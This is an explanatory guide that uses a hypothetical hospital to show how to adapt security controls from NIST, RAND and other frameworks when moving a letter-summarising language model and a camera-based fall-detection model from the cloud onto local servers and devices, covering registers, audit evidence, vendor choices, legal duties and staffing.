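A hypothetical hospital is moving two AI systems off the cloud. A language model that summarises patients' letters will run on an air-gapped server, which staff reach from dedicated terminals on the wards. A second model will run inside 200 networked cameras, 160 indoors and 40 in the car parks, to detect falls and people entering restricted areas. The hospital has fine-tuned the camera model on its own footage.

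### From an old control to a new one

1. List the assets and sites. For each edge system, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends recording what it does, what could happen if it fails, whether a manual fallback exists, and whether it is safety-critical, business-critical or operational.
2. Mark every control that the provider performed, in whole or in part. The old contract covers some of them. For the rest, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) can serve as a checklist, because they go through the whole AICM.
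3. Name one accountable owner for each control. This should be a person with the authority and access to do the job, not a committee. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint government guidance, also calls for someone accountable for an AI system's security.
4. Keep the aim. The owner should write down what harm the control prevents before looking at products, because it is easy to redefine the aim as whatever a product does.
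5. Choose a mechanism that works without the lost assumption. A safeguard for a car-park camera, for example, has to work while a stranger is holding the camera.
6. Define the evidence before installing the mechanism, while it is still possible to choose one that keeps useful records.
7. Record the remaining risk, who accepts it and when they will review it.

An organisation can start with one device. The Canadian Centre suggests asking what the device decides on its own, which inputs influence it, what happens if it fails and what the fallback is. A ward camera decides whether to alert a nurse, based on a picture that poor light or a knocked mounting can spoil. If it fails, the fallback is the next round, and a patient may lie on the floor unnoticed until then. The hospital therefore classes its indoor cameras as safety-critical, though it might not have if it had thought of them as security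 equipment.

### Tailoring a baseline

NIST calls this kind of adjustment tailoring. Its SP 800-53B groups controls into three baselines, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. After picking a baseline, an organisation can rely on common controls, remove controls that do not apply, substitute compensating ones, set values such as retention periods, and add controls or detail. It cannot remove a control just because the control is inconvenient. NIST expects the organisation to account for every control in the baseline and a responsible official to approve the reasons for any removal.

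The choice of baseline can be expensive. The hospital rates its letter server high for confidentiality but low for availability, because staff can read the letters themselves. NIST sets a system's overall impact level by its highest rating, so the server counts as high-impact. The high-impact baseline includes controls such as CP-7, which requires an alternate processing site. Here, that would mean a second GPU server elsewhere.

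However, NIST lets organisations relax controls that support only availability if availability has a lower rating. A risk assessment must support the change, and the change must not weaken the protection of security-relevant information. CP-7 is on NIST's list of such controls, so the hospital can justify doing without the second server. It cannot justify this for fall detection, because an outage could lead to an injury.

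The baselines assume general-purpose systems on a network. NIST names air-gapped systems, digital cameras and systems with sporadic bandwidth as cases that can justify tailoring. The baselines also leave out some threats, including insiders and advanced, persistent attackers. A hospital whose contractors work in the server room has to add controls for insiders, even if it already meets the baseline. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* can help organisations choose additional controls, because it recommends controls from NIST's catalogue for threats to AI systems.

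NIST requires a compensating control to provide "equivalent or comparable protection". It also requires a written rationale and someone to accept the remaining risk. The organisation should look for a suitable control in NIST's catalogue before inventing one.

### Baseline measures from RAND

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, is a starting point more specific to AI. The guide separates baseline controls, which every system should have, from further controls for each stage of a system's life. An accompanying tool suggests controls based on the user's answers.

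RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* is useful here because it has separate tables for cloud and on-premise computing. The on-premise table includes guards, badge and biometric systems, camera surveillance, and tracked disposal of old hardware. Unlike the on-premise table, the cloud table includes continuous monitoring of all systems and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity) for data access. Other RAND tables include monitoring, but a hospital that read only the on-premise table could miss it.

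RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks the controls for each stage by how much risk they might reduce, based on published lists of AI threats. RAND describes this ranking as a starting point, and it may not suit a fleet of cameras. Device theft matters much more to the hospital than to a company that keeps its models in a data centre.

### Five entries in the hospital's register

The table applies the procedure to five of RAND's controls. Codes beginning with COP cover on-premise computing, while those beginning with II cover AI in internal operations and come from the operating stage of RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*. The owners, mechanisms and tests are examples.

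| Control and aim | What the provider did | Owner | Mechanism now | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II.ACA-1: only authorised users reach the letter model | Checked credentials on every request | Head of clinical systems | A login for each member of staff; someone carries in the list of leavers every day | A request without credentials fails; none of 20 recent leavers still has an account | A terminal that someone left logged in |
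| COP.PIS-2: record who enters the server room | Guarded its data centre | Facilities manager | Badge records, plus two ordinary cameras outside the AI fleet | The auditor picks three door openings and sees the matching footage | Misuse by someone with permission to enter |
| COP.DIBS-1: keep logs that nobody can change | Stored the logs | Security officer | Write-once storage that the server's administrators cannot manage | An administrator tries and fails to delete an entry; the officer restores the logs for a day the auditor chooses | False entries from a compromised server |
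| II.IRSO-1: notice misuse of the cameras and respond | Watched the fleet | Fleet manager | An on-site system raises an alarm after 30 minutes of silence | The auditor disconnects a camera unannounced and times the response | Slow manipulation of a camera that keeps reporting |
| COP.PIS-3: track and destroy retired hardware | Wiped and shredded its drives | IT asset manager | Locked storage, signed handovers and witnessed destruction | The auditor traces ten serial numbers from purchase invoices to a working device or a destruction record | A forgotten copy of an encryption key |

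Some details depend on the site. The letter server is isolated and gets no updates from the personnel system, so when someone resigns, a person has to transfer that information manually. The server room needs cameras that are not part of the AI fleet, because an attacker who controlled the fleet could otherwise erase the footage of their visit.

RAND sets a 90-day retention period for camera footage and access logs. The hospital could keep footage for that long but keep badge records, which take up little space, for 18 months in case it discovers an incident late.

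The badge system is a common control that also protects the pharmacy. NIST requires each system's owner to decide whether such a control is sufficient for that system. A badge system that does not record when someone opens a door with a mechanical key might be good enough for a storeroom but not for the AI server.

### What an auditor should accept

CoSAI sorts evidence into five categories: governance documents such as policies, technical records such as configurations, operational records such as logs, assessments such as penetration tests, and third-party attestations. Records and assessments matter most for the hospital's own departments.

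A policy shows only what the hospital intended to do. Good evidence is something the control's owner could not easily produce alone. For instance, the disposal test starts from purchase invoices because the asset manager's list would not include a camera they had lost track of.

The hospital will have to write many of these tests itself. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives practical examples for the UK government's voluntary code but deliberately leaves out how to verify conformity. One example is a hospital chatbot, but that chatbot uses an outside provider's model through an API.

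Software can check the model version that each of the 200 cameras reports, but a physical inspection usually covers only a sample. If ten cameras have been altered, a random sample of 20 has a 66% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 50 has a 95% chance.

NIST also suggests assessing controls that serve the same purpose as a group, because if one fails, the others may still achieve that purpose. The hospital could stage the theft of a camera and measure how long staff take to notice, identify the device and revoke its credentials. This tests the inventory, the alarm and the revocation process together. The auditor should choose a time when a nurse is in the room, since the camera detects falls and removing it could endanger a patient.

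### A control the hospital cannot meet

The deployment part of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* includes MW.SSI-1, "Store weights on secure servers, not local devices," which a camera that runs its own model cannot comply with because the weights have to be on the camera.

The hospital could instead stream all the video to a server in a locked room and run the model there. At 4 Mbit/s each, 200 cameras would produce 800 Mbit/s, most of the capacity of an ordinary gigabit link. A more serious problem is that one failed network switch could stop fall detection on several wards.

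The hospital can move the model from the 40 car-park cameras to a connected server, leaving no weights on those cameras, while the 160 indoor cameras keep theirs. The car-park cameras are the easiest to steal, no patient depends on them for fall detection, and together they need only 160 Mbit/s.

For the indoor cameras, the hospital encrypts each model with a key tied to the device, turns off detailed confidence scores and gives every camera its own credentials. These measures help, but they do not protect the weights from a specialist with a probe as well as a locked server room would. The hospital should therefore not record them as a full compensating control. The entry could read:

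> The 40 car-park cameras meet MW.SSI-1, but the 160 indoor cameras do not, because they must keep detecting falls when the network fails. Device encryption, separate credentials and theft alarms reduce the risk. Someone who steals an indoor camera may still recover part of the model and learn whose footage trained it. The chief executive accepts this risk for 12 months. The fleet manager will reopen the decision sooner if a camera disappears or researchers extract a complete model from a similar chip.

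The chief executive should assume that a camera will be stolen. If one indoor camera in 1,000 disappears each year, the hospital has a 72% chance of losing at least one of its 160 over eight years (1 − 0.999¹²⁸⁰). The hospital can also make a theft less harmful by retraining the model on footage of staff volunteers, so that the weights contain nothing about patients. This may be cheaper than protecting the cameras further.

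An auditor should prefer this entry to a claim that the hospital has met the control, because managers can see from it which decision they still have to make.

### Adapt, buy or stay in the cloud?

The hospital could adapt all its controls in-house, buy a managed system for its own site, or leave its riskiest work with a cloud provider. "Managed" can mean different things, so a buyer should ask who patches the system, who holds the keys and what works without a connection.

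The customer does much of the work of securing Google's air-gapped appliance. According to Google's *Shared responsibility model*, updated in April 2026, Google supplies a tamper-resistant device and publishes security updates. The customer restricts physical access, installs the updates, watches for alerts and schedules log transfers. Google also warns that no strong boundary separates the customer's applications from the operating system, so an application could weaken the security settings or break the update mechanism.

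The full air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud fills racks in a data centre. It encrypts stored data automatically and gives customers the option to control their own keys, according to Google's *Encryption at rest*. Google stores the keys for individual storage volumes in an external hardware security module. However, neither Google nor the site's operator will monitor or fix software that the customer installs from Google's marketplace unless a contract requires them to, according to Google's *Shared responsibility model* for this version.

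The connected version enters what Google calls survivability mode when the link fails. According to Google's *Security best practices*, a machine that restarts in this mode can rejoin the others only if the customer has set a reboot window in advance. During that window, it can rejoin even if the customer has disabled or deleted its storage key. With an eight-hour window, the service can recover quickly from a brief power cut, but a suspect machine might still be able to rejoin for up to eight hours after the customer deletes its key. Choosing the length of a key lease involves the same trade-off.

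Microsoft says its disconnected products cover infrastructure management, email, shared documents and large AI models. It promises support, including updates, for its local AI models, while the customer controls the data and hardware. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analysis firm, reports that disconnected operation needs significantly more resources because the customer has to host the whole management system. Customers also have to show a "validated business need".

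Techzine's *Microsoft Azure Local, 365 Local generally available* suggests that sites may fall up to six months behind on updates. A hospital could therefore stay within that limit and still lack months of security fixes, so it should set a shorter limit of its own.

Amazon Web Services also sells on-site systems, but CoSAI noted in May 2026 that Amazon had published no shared responsibility model for AI. A buyer should have Amazon's answers to the three questions written into the contract.

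| Product | Who patches | Who holds the keys | What works when disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google air-gapped appliance | Google publishes updates; the customer installs them | The customer holds the administrator credentials; the contract should settle who holds the encryption keys | Local applications |
| Google air-gapped racks | The site's operator; the customer looks after marketplace software | The customer can choose to control them | All local services |
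| Google connected | Google | The customer can choose to control them | Local services, but restarted machines may not rejoin |
| Microsoft disconnected | Microsoft supplies and supports updates; the customer hosts the management system | The contract should settle this | Management, office software and large models |

None of these products covers the hospital's 200 cameras, so buying one would address only the server. A managed rack is also a lot of equipment for one model that summarises letters. It makes more sense for an organisation with several sensitive systems, because those systems can share the same patching, key management and guards.

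Whether the riskiest work belongs in the cloud depends on the kind of risk. Patients' letters do the most harm if they leak, which favours a local server. A highly capable coding agent could do the most harm if someone misuses it, which favours a hosted service whose provider monitors for abuse.

| Choice | Suits | What the hospital still does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt in-house | Modest models and a stable IT team | Everything | Dependence on a few people |
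| Buy a managed on-site system | Several sensitive systems on one site | Physical security, user accounts and often installing updates | Gaps between the vendor's duties and the hospital's |
| Keep the riskiest work in the cloud | Powerful models that need outside monitoring | User accounts, data rules and checks on the provider | Data leaves the site; the service stops if the connection fails |

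This hospital would probably do best to adapt the controls for the letter server and the cameras in-house, and to use a hosted coding agent for IT work that involves no patient data. It would then need a rule and some monitoring to stop staff from pasting patients' letters into the hosted agent.

### Legal duties

A hospital can pay someone else to run its AI and still be liable for the results. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot misstated the bereavement policy. An organisation could be liable in the same way for a local model's mistakes.

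In the European Union, the register should cover the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act in particular. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, such as the company that makes the cameras. The AI Act's obligations depend on a system's level of risk. Its cybersecurity requirement applies to high-risk systems and falls mainly on the provider, usually the developer. The organisation that uses the system has other duties.

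The hospital's lawyers should check whether fall detection counts as high-risk and whether fine-tuning the camera model makes the hospital its provider. Both laws take effect in stages, so each entry should give the date its duty begins, taken from the official text in force. The lawyers should recheck that date whenever the EU amends either law.

The hospital's security also depends on the camera manufacturer. Before buying, the hospital should get written commitments on how long the manufacturer will supply security updates and how quickly it will report flaws that attackers are exploiting. CoSAI expects a model's provider to supply at least a description of the model and its training data, bias evaluations, adversarial test results and a software bill of materials.

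NIST does not allow organisations to tailor out legally required controls, although some legal requirements apply only in certain circumstances. The hospital should mark the entries for these controls so that nobody later removes one to save money. Sotiropoulos notes that organisations that follow the voluntary UK code must still meet their other regulatory obligations.

### Can a small organisation staff this?

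NIST assumes in its baselines that an organisation has the people and infrastructure to implement them, but warns that municipalities, first responders and small businesses may not. Pan and colleagues leave staff out of their cost estimate, so it does not establish how much such shortages matter.

A rough estimate for the hospital shows where the difficulty lies. The figures are invented, and an organisation should replace them with its own.

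| Task | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Carry updates to the isolated server | 2 people × 1.5 hours × 52 weeks | 156 |
| Review the letter model's logs | 3 hours × 52 weeks | 156 |
| Check camera versions and silent devices | 2 hours × 52 weeks | 104 |
| Inspect the cameras | 200 cameras × 2 visits × 20 minutes | 133 |
| Test and install patches | 16 hours × 12 months | 192 |
| Review access, run exercises and prepare for the audit | 20 hours × 4 quarters | 80 |
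| Total | | 821 |

If a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, this is about half a post. A hospital can probably staff that, but a clinic with one IT worker may not be able to.

Constant cover is much harder, because keeping one person on watch for all 8,760 hours of the year takes more than five full-time staff. The hospital can have its existing security desk respond to camera alarms, and set the letter server to cut off access automatically if something looks wrong at night. Neither measure replaces a security analyst, so the hospital would still need an outside specialist on call for serious incidents.

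Small teams also struggle with rules that require two people. NIST suggests that a small organisation that cannot separate duties could instead use more frequent audits, role-specific training or stricter staff screening. More frequent audits help only if someone else carries them out, so a clinic gains very little when its only administrator reviews their own logs.

The Canadian Centre recommends that small and medium-sized organisations turn on the protection built into their devices and use a managed or built-in cloud monitoring service. This is realistic advice for connected cameras, but a cloud service cannot monitor an air-gapped server. An air gap therefore adds work and rules out one of the cheapest sources of help, so a small organisation should air-gap a server only if it has a strong reason.

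The objection is right for some organisations. A clinic that cannot name an owner and a deputy for patching should not run its own model server. It could use a hosted service with suitable terms on data location, or buy a system whose vendor agrees in writing to install the patches. It could also decide it does not need AI for the task.
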